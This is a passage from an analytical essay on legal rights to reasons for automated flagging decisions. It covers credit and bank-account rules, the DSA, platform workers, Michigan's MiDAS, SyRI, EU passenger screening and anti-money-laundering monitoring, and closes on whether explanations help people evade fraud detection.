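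The larger gap is in what counts as an adverse action. Refusing to authorise a purchase at the till usually doesn't count, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. So when a fraud detector blocks a payment, the cardholder usually has no right to reasons under ECOA. ECOA also doesn't cover ordinary deposit accounts. If a bank closes one because of alerts from its own transaction monitoring, the FCRA doesn't help the customer either, because the bank used no outside report. Americans therefore often can't demand reasons when a bank closes their current account, though they can when it refuses them a credit card.

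EU law goes further, at least when someone applies to open a bank account. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the Payment Accounts Directive requires a bank that refuses someone an account to give specific reasons immediately and in writing, with exceptions for national security and for action against money laundering.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB has published two circulars applying these rules to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a model too complex for them to understand. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) warned lenders against picking the closest item on the regulation's sample checklist if it did not accurately state the reason. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, giving "income insufficient" as the reason would probably not be enough.

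The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents it no longer maintains. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the withdrawal notice described the step as "not necessarily final" because the CFPB planned to continue reviewing which documents to keep.

The CFPB withdrew its guidance but left the statute, the regulation and the official commentary in force. The commentary requires lenders to give the actual reasons and makes no exception for those who can't work them out. The sample forms were also still in Regulation B when CustomsMobile checked its copy for updates on 24 August 2026. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation, though judges are free to ignore them. The withdrawal mostly removed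 a clear warning to lenders about complex models and a source that applicants could easily cite.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires an online service to provide a statement of reasons when it restricts content, payments or accounts because something a user posted is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must describe the restriction and the facts the service relied on, identify the law or contract term, and explain why the content violates it. It must also explain how the user can challenge the decision, and be specific enough to make a challenge practical.

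The only item on the list that concerns automation is that the service must say whether it used automated means to find the content or to decide what to do about it. It does not have to describe the detector or give its score. If a classifier removes a seller's listing as counterfeit, the seller should learn which listing was removed, which rule applied and why the listing seemed to break it.

Article 17 does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, which in practice means spam. If a spam detector flags a user's content by mistake, the user is still entitled to a statement of reasons, but a service that relies on its detector won't send one.

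Platforms must also file their statements, without personal data, in a public database. In the 180 days to early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received about 3.8 billion statements, or 21 million a day, and platforms reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated. At that volume, software has to write nearly all of the reasons, and they often lack detail. Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. These figures are rough because the sample was small and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding. The database copy can also be less detailed than the notice the user received.

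Larger studies find a similar pattern. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms, not on any law. They partly blame the form, which includes the category "other violation" of the terms, a description that fits anything a platform prohibits. The Act also asks for statements to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but gives no benchmark. Even the information on automation may be unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, cite earlier findings that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in their own reports but submitted conflicting information to the database.

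Users with enough information to challenge a platform's decision seem to have a real chance of success. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. The error rate across all decisions is surely lower, because people with weak cases are less likely to complain.

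### Suspended platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives more rights to people who work through apps. Under Article 11, a platform that suspends, restricts or closes a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The duty covers decisions that an automated system took or merely "supported", so adding a human reviewer does not remove it. The worker can also discuss the facts with a contact person at the platform who has the training and authority to do so. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation where it can't.

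Two neighbouring articles cover what Article 11 leaves out. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close an account, which would have ruled out Tomasz's automatic suspension. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers in advance which main parameters their systems use, how much each one counts, and on what grounds they suspend accounts. Workers therefore get a general description of the system in one document and the facts of their case in another.

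Few workers can use these rights yet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted all of these except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so in most of the EU a courier can't yet sue a platform for breaching Article 11.

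### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan offers the clearest example of what happens when a notice leaves out the facts. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and detect fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' statements to the agency with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. For nearly two years, it could then determine that a claimant had committed fraud without anyone reviewing the case.

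MiDAS created some of the mismatches by averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter but claimants reported them by the week, so MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly over the 13 weeks. If a worker earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings for the next seven, her employer would report $7,800. MiDAS would divide that by 13 and calculate that she earned $600 every week, including the seven in which she claimed benefits.

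The system then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. It left out what had made the agency suspicious. Claimants had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud.

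The notice of determination that followed said, in general terms, that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. It left out the wage figure, the weeks in question and the averaging. The agency demanded repayment and added a penalty of four times that amount. If the worker in the example had received $300 a week for seven weeks, she would have owed $2,100 in benefits and $8,400 in penalties, before interest. The agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

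The state rechecked 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, did not involve fraud. The completed review covered 40,195 fully automated findings and found that 85% were wrong. Among another 22,589 findings in which staff had some part, 44% were wrong. These are shares of the people MiDAS found to have committed fraud, not of everyone who claimed benefits. The agency was therefore imposing penalties based on fully automated findings that had a precision of about 15%.

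Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in 2015, in *Zynda v. Arwood*. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review the old ones. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to give agency officials immunity from claims that they had denied people due process. The case was at an early stage, so the court had to assume that the claimants' account was true.

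Compensation came through a case in the state courts. The agency had seized Grant Bauserman's tax refund over a fraud finding that it later withdrew. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that he and others could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million a few months later.

### What due process requires a notice to reveal

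The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and the courts count unemployment benefits and many public jobs as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give a person notice detailing its reasons, and an effective chance to answer them, before stopping their welfare payments. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the amount of procedure required depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government.

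MiDAS did badly on nearly every part of that test. The penalties were ruinous, most of the findings were wrong, and the missing safeguard would have been easy to provide. The notice could have said, "Your employer reported $7,800 for January to March, and we assumed you earned it evenly across all 13 weeks." The worker would then have known exactly what to dispute, and could have answered with her last pay slip without seeing any code.

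*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) is a harder case for those who would explain a decision without explaining the system behind it. Houston rated its teachers partly with software from the company SAS, which used test scores to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' progress. The district used teachers' low scores as grounds for ending their contracts. The teachers knew that the decision was based on their scores, but they could not check them because SAS kept its equations and code secret. Even their expert witness, who had far more access than any teacher would, could not reproduce the results. The district did not verify the scores, and it did not promptly fix mistakes because correcting one teacher's score could have changed everyone else's.

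The federal judge refused to dismiss the due process claim, reasoning that a teacher who can't verify a score has no meaningful way to show it is wrong. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but suggested that if the district wanted to keep the software private, the remedy might be to stop using it for dismissals. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to end teachers' contracts based on scores that remained unverifiable.

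Together the cases suggest that a government notice must give the facts in enough detail for the person to find a mistake, and that a number from a model doesn't meet this standard unless someone can check it. The second point has weaker support because Houston was one trial court's ruling before any trial, and other courts need not follow it. These rules also don't bind private banks or platforms, where people have only the rights that statutes give them.

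### Reasons that are true but incomplete

Critics of specific reasons object that a notice can list only true facts and still not show why they led to an alert. A lender that cites "length of residence" has complied with Regulation B, but the applicant doesn't know whether two more years at the same address would have made any difference. Her short residence may have mattered only in combination with a new phone number. A lender using a complex model also often derives its reasons from feature attributions, which can be unstable. Brandes found that a decision record with false contents can pass every automatic check for completeness.

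Defenders can reply that the facts are usually enough to tell the flagged person what to disprove. If the facts are right but the rule applied to them is bad, one person can't do much about it, and a court or regulator is better placed to examine the rule. A full account of the model could even make it harder to find the three payments that matter among 280 features. The duty of accuracy also has some force. Citibank's notices broke the law because the reasons they gave were not the real ones, and the CFPB could prove it from the bank's own messages without examining a model.

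That reply does not fully work for MiDAS. The fact behind the worker's alert, that her employer had reported $7,800, was correct. A notice that gave only this fact would have left her puzzled, since she had never denied earning the money. The mistake was in the step from the fact to the conclusion, so she needed to see that step too. The EU has the better rule on this point. The Digital Services Act requires something close to this when it makes a platform explain why content breaks a rule, whereas Regulation B expressly lets lenders leave that step out.

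The step is easy to state when it is a written rule or an analyst's judgement, but a trained model's step may be impossible to put in a sentence. OCBC could tell a customer that money had arrived and left within a day and that an analyst had found no innocent explanation, and the customer could then supply one. If the bank had frozen the account on the model's score alone, it could have told her little more than that she resembled earlier money mules. She could confirm that every payment on the list was correct and still not know what to dispute.

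## Letting courts and regulators examine the system itself

A bank customer flagged only because she resembles earlier money mules can't find out whether the model that flagged her works well. Someone who could inspect the model and its results across all customers might be able to. Supporters of system-wide review argue that monitoring a whole population intrudes on everyone, including the people it never flags, so whoever runs the monitoring should have to justify it as a whole to a body able to test it.

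Individual explanations can fail to show where a system was used. In an invented example, two districts each have 10,000 households on benefits, and 100 in each are claiming fraudulently. The city runs its detector only in the first district, where it raises 400 alerts, 60 of them correct. The city could give all 400 households a full and truthful explanation, including which records didn't match, and none of them would learn that it had never checked the other district. The city's files would contain 60 fraudsters from the first district and none from the second, which would seem to justify searching the first district again.

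In Europe, this position is legally based on the right to private life. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only when a law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The benefit must be in proportion to the intrusion, and there must be no milder measure that would be enough. Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lead to a similar test.

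### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the law behind it violated Article 8, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system chose people.

Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a joint project. They supplied records from up to 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, debts and education. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and marked anyone who scored above a preset cut-off as a potential hit. The agency then restored the identities, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided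 which hits deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report on each person they selected. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person.

The government disclosed only a few examples of possible indicators, such as enormous growth in a benefit claimant's bank balance within a year. An earlier Dutch project had compared the water consumption of benefit claimants in 65 municipalities with the living arrangements they had declared.

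Several civil society groups sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The claimants described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning. The government replied that it was a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The judges could not verify this because the government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour. Based on what ministers had told parliament, the judges accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but they noted that the law would have allowed it.

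The judges agreed with the government that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify new detection technology, and they did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. But they rejected the law because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The law contained no information on which facts could justifiably point to fraud, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report without that information.

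The judges could not rule out bias either. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. That was not necessarily unlawful, but with so much data the system might have linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The inspectorate's analysts checked the hits for mistakes, but the judges did not think this was enough, because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret. They also objected that each participating body decided whether its own data were necessary, and that no independent body assessed beforehand whether linking all the data was justified.

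The judges objected that there was neither insight into the government's fraud model nor other legal safeguards to make up for that. They did not require the government to publish its models, and they refused to order disclosure of those used in two projects. A law that kept the model secret but let an independent body test it might therefore have survived. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. It is still the decision of one district court, and courts in other countries need not follow it.

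### Screening air passengers

Two years later the CJEU ruled on a much larger system and let it continue. Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The data include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Before the flight arrives or departs, software compares the data with databases and preset criteria. The criteria are meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals the police don't yet know about.

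National authorities gave the European Commission (2020) examples of these criteria. They look for tickets bought through travel agencies that traffickers are known to use, routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, and luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court found that the directive seriously interfered with passengers' rights because it set up continuous and untargeted surveillance of everyone who flew. The court upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly. Units may compare passengers with databases of wanted people and objects, but not with whatever intelligence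 files they find useful. They may look only for terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. A country may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a real terrorist threat, and at other times it may screen only selected flights.

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this rules out machine learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". They added that such technology is opaque, so it may be impossible to know why a program flagged a passenger. A human reviewer would then have little to check, and the passenger could lose the chance to challenge the result in court.

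The judges' wording does not clearly extend this ban to a model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged, as a bank might, because such a model does not rewrite its own criteria. But their concern about opacity still applies, so a passenger information unit that wanted to use a fixed but complex model would at least have to show that its staff could tell why each passenger had matched.

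Units may not base the preset criteria on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. Neutrally worded criteria are also prohibited if they put people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect, and must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. Units must review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false alarms.

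A member of the unit's staff must check every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The unit must have clear, objective rules for these checks and keep records of the checks. It may not pass on a match if the check produces no reasonable suspicion or if staff have reason to think the match is discriminatory. Authorities that later act against a passenger must give the human assessment priority over the software's result where the two conflict.

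**What the passenger may learn.** The judges gave different people access to different information:

| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The passenger, before going to court | How the criteria and the software work, in enough detail to decide whether to sue, but not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| The court | All the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the software applies them |
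| The passenger, once in court | The same as the court, except where State security is threatened |
| The unit's data protection officer | All data the unit processes, including the criteria and databases |
| The national supervisory authority | The criteria and databases, when it investigates or audits the unit |

In passenger screening, the court and the supervisory authority can see the criteria even when they are kept secret from the passenger, and the passenger can usually see them by suing. This is the main difference from SyRI, where the Dutch government kept its model from the judges who had to decide whether the system was lawful.

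### How often the passenger matches are right

The Commission's 2020 review of the directive reported that automated screening in 2019 picked out 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected. After human review, the units passed on 0.11% of passengers to the authorities for further examination. For every million passengers, the software therefore flagged 5,900 and the units passed on 1,100. The precision, counting everyone the units passed on as a correct match, was

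0.11 / 0.59 = 18.6%.

The CJEU's figure was slightly worse. Using the Commission's data for 2018 and 2019, the court found that at least five in six of the people flagged had been wrongly matched, so precision was at most 16.7%.

Both figures likely overstate the system's accuracy, because the 1,100 were passengers whom staff still considered worth examining, not people shown to be terrorists or criminals. If one in ten of them were involved in serious crime, only 110 of the original 5,900 matches (1.9%) would have been right.

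The judges accepted that so many false matches limited the system's suitability but did not find it unsuitable, because screening had already identified some dangerous passengers and suitability depended mainly on whether human review worked properly. The judges did not set a minimum share of matches that had to be correct. To show that screening works, the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) relies largely on examples from national authorities, including arrests of people previously unknown to the police. The Commission also argued that the airlines had already collected the data for their own purposes, and that nobody looks further at most passengers' data because it matches nothing.

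The digital rights network EDRi regretted the outcome in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). It has a point about the evidence, because a system that screens everyone who flies in or out of the EU will find some criminals even if it is poorly designed. Examples of success therefore don't show that it finds enough of them to justify the intrusion. The judgment is much stricter about who must be able to inspect the system than about how well the system must perform.

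### Whether money-laundering monitoring passes the same test

Banks monitor even more people than passenger information units do, and EU law requires this monitoring. Astrid Bertrand, Winston Maxwell and Xavier Vamparys applied the proportionality test to it in a 2021 article, *Do AI-based anti-money laundering (AML) systems violate European fundamental rights?*, and concluded that the monitoring might fail the test.

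Banks analyse the transactions of all their customers, even though almost none of them are suspected of anything, and report suspicious transactions to the state. Courts that have allowed mass processing of this kind have demanded clear and precise rules on its scope and safeguards. Money-laundering law requires banks to monitor transactions but leaves most of the choice of data and methods to them. It is also hard to show that the monitoring works, because the authorities seldom tell a bank what became of its reports. The bank therefore can't tell which alerts led to a launderer and which cast suspicion on an honest customer. Without that information, nobody can weigh the benefit of the monitoring against its intrusion on customers' privacy.

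The judgment on air passengers, a year later, gives part of an answer. The judges listed money laundering among offences that are "inherently and indisputably extremely serious", so fighting it can justify a serious interference with private life. They also accepted a system in which most matches were wrong, provided that people checked each one. Banks such as OCBC have analysts to do that. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automated processing to decide whether to turn away or drop a customer.

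The same judgment also helps the critics. The judges held that fighting ordinary crime cannot justify such a serious interference, and the passenger directive covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. But EU money-laundering law covers the proceeds of any offence with a maximum sentence of more than one year. The judges were also reassured that booking data reveal only certain aspects of a person's life, mostly to do with air travel, and that the directive prohibits the processing of sensitive data. Bank transactions, by contrast, can reveal sensitive facts, such as that someone donates to a mosque, pays union dues or sees a psychiatrist.

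The critics therefore have a stronger case against the rules' vagueness than against monitoring itself. A court that followed the passenger judgment would be more likely to require tighter limits and better evidence than to stop banks from monitoring payments.

### What bank supervisors ask to see

Bank supervisors already have the access that the Dutch judges lacked. They can go into a bank, ask for its model and select individual cases to examine. They mainly want to know whether the bank's monitoring works.

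The bank's documentation should let someone who did not build the model understand it. For a model like OCBC's, the documentation would cover where the past cases came from, what each feature measures, what the developers assumed and where the model is unreliable. If the bank buys the model from a vendor, the vendor may keep the code secret, but the bank is still expected to find out how the model works and test it.

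Validation means testing whether the model does what the bank needs. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, compare its output with what later happened, and keep checking its performance as customers and products change. They need the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them, and the influence to get them fixed.

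Supervisors also want to know why the bank set its alert threshold where it did. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks it supervises to document the thresholds in their monitoring systems and keep checking whether they are still appropriate. One common method is to sample accounts that score just below the threshold. Suppose a bank raises alerts at 0.80, and 2,000 accounts score between 0.70 and 0.80. Its analysts review a random 200 of them and find 6 that look suspicious, which suggests about 60 in the whole group. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would catch those 60, but analysts would have to review 2,000 more accounts, of which only about 3% would look suspicious. The bank can reasonably decide either way, as long as it can show the supervisor the test and its reasons. Such sampling would also help OCBC estimate how many mules its model misses.

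A supervisor may ask why the system raised a particular alert and why the analyst closed or reported it. The supervisor may also pick a customer who turned out to be laundering money and ask why the system did not flag them. Under a written rule, the answer might be that the customer made nine transfers and the rule required ten. With a trained model, the bank would have to show what kept the score down, such as a long account history and a regular salary that outweighed a burst of incoming money. None of the rights discussed so far would produce this explanation, because they depend on the customer complaining, which an undetected launderer would not do.

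American rules are less strict about suspicions that a bank investigates and drops. In October 2025, the Treasury's financial crimes unit and the banking agencies told banks that they do not have to document a decision against filing a suspicious activity report.

Supervisors can examine a bank's model, but their power to reject it is limited. The Dutch central bank had ordered bunq, the online bank that later resisted explaining its fraud detection to a customer, to change how it checked its customers. One complaint was that bunq used data about customers to infer why they wanted an account, instead of asking each of them in detail. In October 2022, the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with bunq on this point, although it upheld some of the central bank's other criticisms. The law set the result a bank had to achieve and let the bank choose the method, so the central bank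 had to show that bunq's method did not achieve that result, and showing that the method was unfamiliar was not enough. The case was mostly about customer checks rather than explaining alerts, but the same reasoning would favour a bank that could prove its model worked over one that could only describe it.

Proof of performance matters more as models become harder to explain. In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio, Fernando Restoy and Jeffery Yong write that few financial regulators have explicit rules on explainability. Most rely on general guidance about models, which assumes that a bank can understand and justify what its model does. That assumption may not hold for complex AI models, and the techniques for explaining them can be inaccurate or unstable. *Managing explanations* suggests that regulators could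 accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For monitoring, error rates and tests on past cases would then matter more, and written reasons would matter less.

### The new American guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly issued new guidance on model risk. It replaced American regulators' 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on how that guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the new version rescinds the 2011 guidance, though much writing on this subject still cites it.

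The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a supervisor will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A bank can still face action if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Separate legislation still requires banks to monitor for money laundering.

The definition of a model excludes simple written rules with no statistical theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing to cover. If OCBC were an American bank, the guidance would apply to the model that scores its customers, but not to the language model that writes the red flags for its analysts. The bank would have to decide for itself how to control the language model. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to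 ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

The guidance mentions measures of interpretability as one practical way to check a model's design, alongside comparing the model with others. It does not call for banks to give reasons for each alert, so a bank could follow it closely and still be unable to tell a particular customer why it had flagged her.

### What this leaves the flagged person

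Flagged people may get nothing from a court's or regulator's examination of the system. An audit may establish that four in five alerts are wrong, but an honest customer still has to persuade the bank that hers is one of them. The people SyRI had flagged did not learn why from the judgment in The Hague. The judges refused to order the government to disclose the models. They also refused to order it to destroy all the data it had collected, because they considered that demand too general.

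A supervisor may not be looking for harm to customers either. The Federal Reserve defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so harm to a wrongly flagged customer matters mostly if it eventually costs money. Supervisors can fine a bank heavily for missing a money launderer, whereas an honest customer who loses her account may just go to another bank. A bank that responds to these incentives will set its alert threshold low and tolerate more false alarms. The customer can't easily find out that the supervisor has approved the model, let alone challenge the supervisor's reasons. The tipping-off ban may also stop the bank from telling her that it reported her.

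Supporters reply that system-wide review protects people whom individual rights don't reach. Most people with a SyRI risk report didn't know it existed, so they could not have asked for an explanation, but the judgment removed the legal basis for flagging them. In Michigan, a claimant with a perfect explanation could have shown only that her own fraud finding was wrong, whereas the state's review showed that most of the fully automated findings were wrong. An investigator who finds a faulty rule can have it changed for everyone, including people who would never have complained.

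That is a good argument for examining the system, but not for denying people reasons. Michigan's claimants still needed specific reasons to clear their names before the review. For air passengers, the CJEU required both supervisory access to the criteria and enough information for a passenger to decide whether to sue. Bank customers have an even greater need for information they can use themselves, because the supervisor's first concern is money laundering that banks miss.

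## Withholding reasons to protect detection

A bank that tells flagged customers which payments looked suspicious also tells any criminals among them. In the earlier example of a bank with 1,000,000 accounts, full explanations would go to 9,990 honest customers and 900 fraudsters. The honest customers could use the explanations to clear their names, but the fraudsters could use them to move their money or avoid an alert next time. Banks, police forces and security agencies therefore argue that the duty to explain must not apply when explaining would defeat the purpose of the monitoring.

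People who argue for withholding reasons often treat three claims as one: that an explanation warns a particular suspect, that it teaches other people how the detector works, and that it endangers security by exposing an informant or an intelligence method. Each claim depends on different facts, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Warning the suspect

Warning a suspect does harm if they don't already know about the suspicion and can still act on the warning. The main reason for secrecy, according to Recital 145 of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), is to give the authorities a chance to freeze and seize the money. Under Article 71, a bank must normally hold back a suspicious payment until it has reported it. If the authorities send no instructions within three working days, the bank may let the payment go after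 weighing the risks. During those days, telling a customer truthfully why her transfer hasn't arrived could do the most damage.

The argument for withholding reasons is weaker once the bank has closed the account, because the closure is itself a warning. A launderer who loses his account after a burst of transfers can guess why, but an honest customer often can't, since she did nothing she would think of as suspicious.

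Recital 145 also notes that a suspicious transaction is not an indication of criminal activity, and that disclosing a report might tarnish the reputations of the people involved. That risk is a good reason not to tell the customer's employer, but it does not explain why the bank should keep the matter from the customer herself.

### What a bank may tell a customer whose account it closes

American banks send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and the Bank Secrecy Act forbids them to reveal that a report exists. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, which FinCEN and four banking regulators issued on 2 September 2026, explains how far the ban goes. The agencies want secrecy because disclosure could alert suspects, deter banks from reporting and endanger the people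 who file reports. But the ban does not cover the facts, transactions and documents on which a report is based.

A bank can therefore discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the payments that concerned it. It can also tell a customer that it is closing her account over suspected fraud, or ask where the money came from. It may do this even if someone who knows the reporting rules could infer that it has probably filed a report. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a legal commentary, concludes that banks can likely say more than some of them had thought. But the joint statement does not require banks to say anything, so customers have a right to reasons only if it comes from another source.

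The EU's ban is wider. Article 73 of the EU regulation forbids a bank to tell the customer that it has reported her or will do so. It also forbids the bank to disclose that it has assessed her transactions for a possible report, or that anyone is or may be carrying out a money-laundering analysis. The article has no express exception for the underlying facts. The table applies the two bans to sentences a bank might put in a letter. The entries marked as risky or probable are interpretations that no court has confirmed.

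| Sentence in the letter | United States | EU, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| "On 4 May you received 9,200 and sent 9,100 on within an hour." | Allowed | Probably allowed if nothing else in the letter reveals an assessment |
| "We are closing your account because we suspect fraud." | Usually allowed | Risky, because it may reveal an assessment |
| "Our money-laundering team is analysing your payments." | Risky, because it may point to a report | Forbidden |
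| "We have reported you to the authorities." | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A bank also can't safely tell a customer that it has *not* reported her. When FinCEN issued its confidentiality rule in 2010, it explained that if banks denied reporting some customers and refused to answer others, the refusals would reveal which customers had been reported.

Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime to tell a customer about a report only if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation, so the reason for silence can weaken as the investigation ends. The American and EU bans have no such condition and no end date.

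British customers are also gaining a right to reasons. Under the UK government's (2025) rule changes, a provider that ends an open-ended payment contract made on or after 28 April 2026 must give at least 90 days' notice. It must also give an explanation detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand why the contract is ending (DLA Piper, *Payment services and payment accounts*, 2025). There are limited exceptions (Linklaters, *New rules to protect against de-banking*). The tipping-off offence still applies, so a bank may have to leave out the most important reason.

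### Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) will let banks make decisions using automated processes or AI systems on three conditions. The data must come from the customer checks and monitoring that the regulation requires. A human must intervene meaningfully in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks someone. The customer "may obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and may challenge it, "except in relation to a report as referred to in Article 69", which is a report of suspicion to the authorities.

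The paragraph entitles the customer to an explanation of the decision but does not require the bank to explain its model, its threshold or the logic involved. Recital 150 preserves any further rights under data protection law. The right to an explanation applies even when a human is involved in the decision, because the same paragraph requires human involvement. If an EU bank had analysts investigate each alert, as OCBC does, a customer could therefore ask why it had dropped her as a customer, even if the bank could show that the decision was not solely automated.

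The rights to an explanation and to a challenge don't cover reports to the authorities. A customer can't demand to know why the bank reported her, or ask it to withdraw the report. The exception is less clear when the bank also closes her account. The better reading is that it covers only the report, so the bank must still explain the closure. A bank could argue that the closure was "in relation to" the report and needs no explanation. But banks will often have reported the customers whose accounts they close on suspicion, so this wider reading would remove the right in many of the cases where people need it.

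Even on the better reading, Article 73 limits what the bank can put in its explanation. The bank would also have to write to all customers in much the same way, because if it withheld reasons only when it had filed a report, customers would soon learn to infer a report from a missing explanation. It would probably send a letter that lists the payments or the missing documents without mentioning suspicion. That would help a customer who can produce an invoice, but not one flagged for resembling earlier money mules.

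The bank will still have its full reasons on record, because Article 77 requires it to record what it considered when it assessed a transaction and what it concluded, even if it filed no report. It must keep the record unredacted for five years.

The regulation's drafters seem to have paid little attention to the AI Act. *Combatting financial crime with AI* (2026) finds that coordination between the two laws is limited and that they are inconsistent about what counts as an AI system, what risks it poses and what human oversight means. It warns that this could weaken the AI Act's protection of human rights. Banks will have to decide, for instance, whether the regulation's "meaningful human intervention" satisfies the AI Act's "human oversight".

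### Whether explanations teach evasion

Keeping the rule secret from everyone else is a different aim from keeping one suspect in the dark, and it lasts longer. The threat depends mostly on how cheaply someone can change the input. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled the problem as a game in which an institution publishes its rule and people then adjust to it. Write B for what a person gains by escaping an alert, and c for the cost of the cheapest change that would bring their score below the threshold. They make the change if

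c < B.

Suppose a gang makes €3,000 from each mule account and would lose €50 by waiting two days to forward the money. If it learns that forwarding within a day raises the score, it will wait. Age is also unsafe to disclose, even though nobody can change it, because a recruiter who learned that OCBC's model gives older customers higher scores could look for younger mules.

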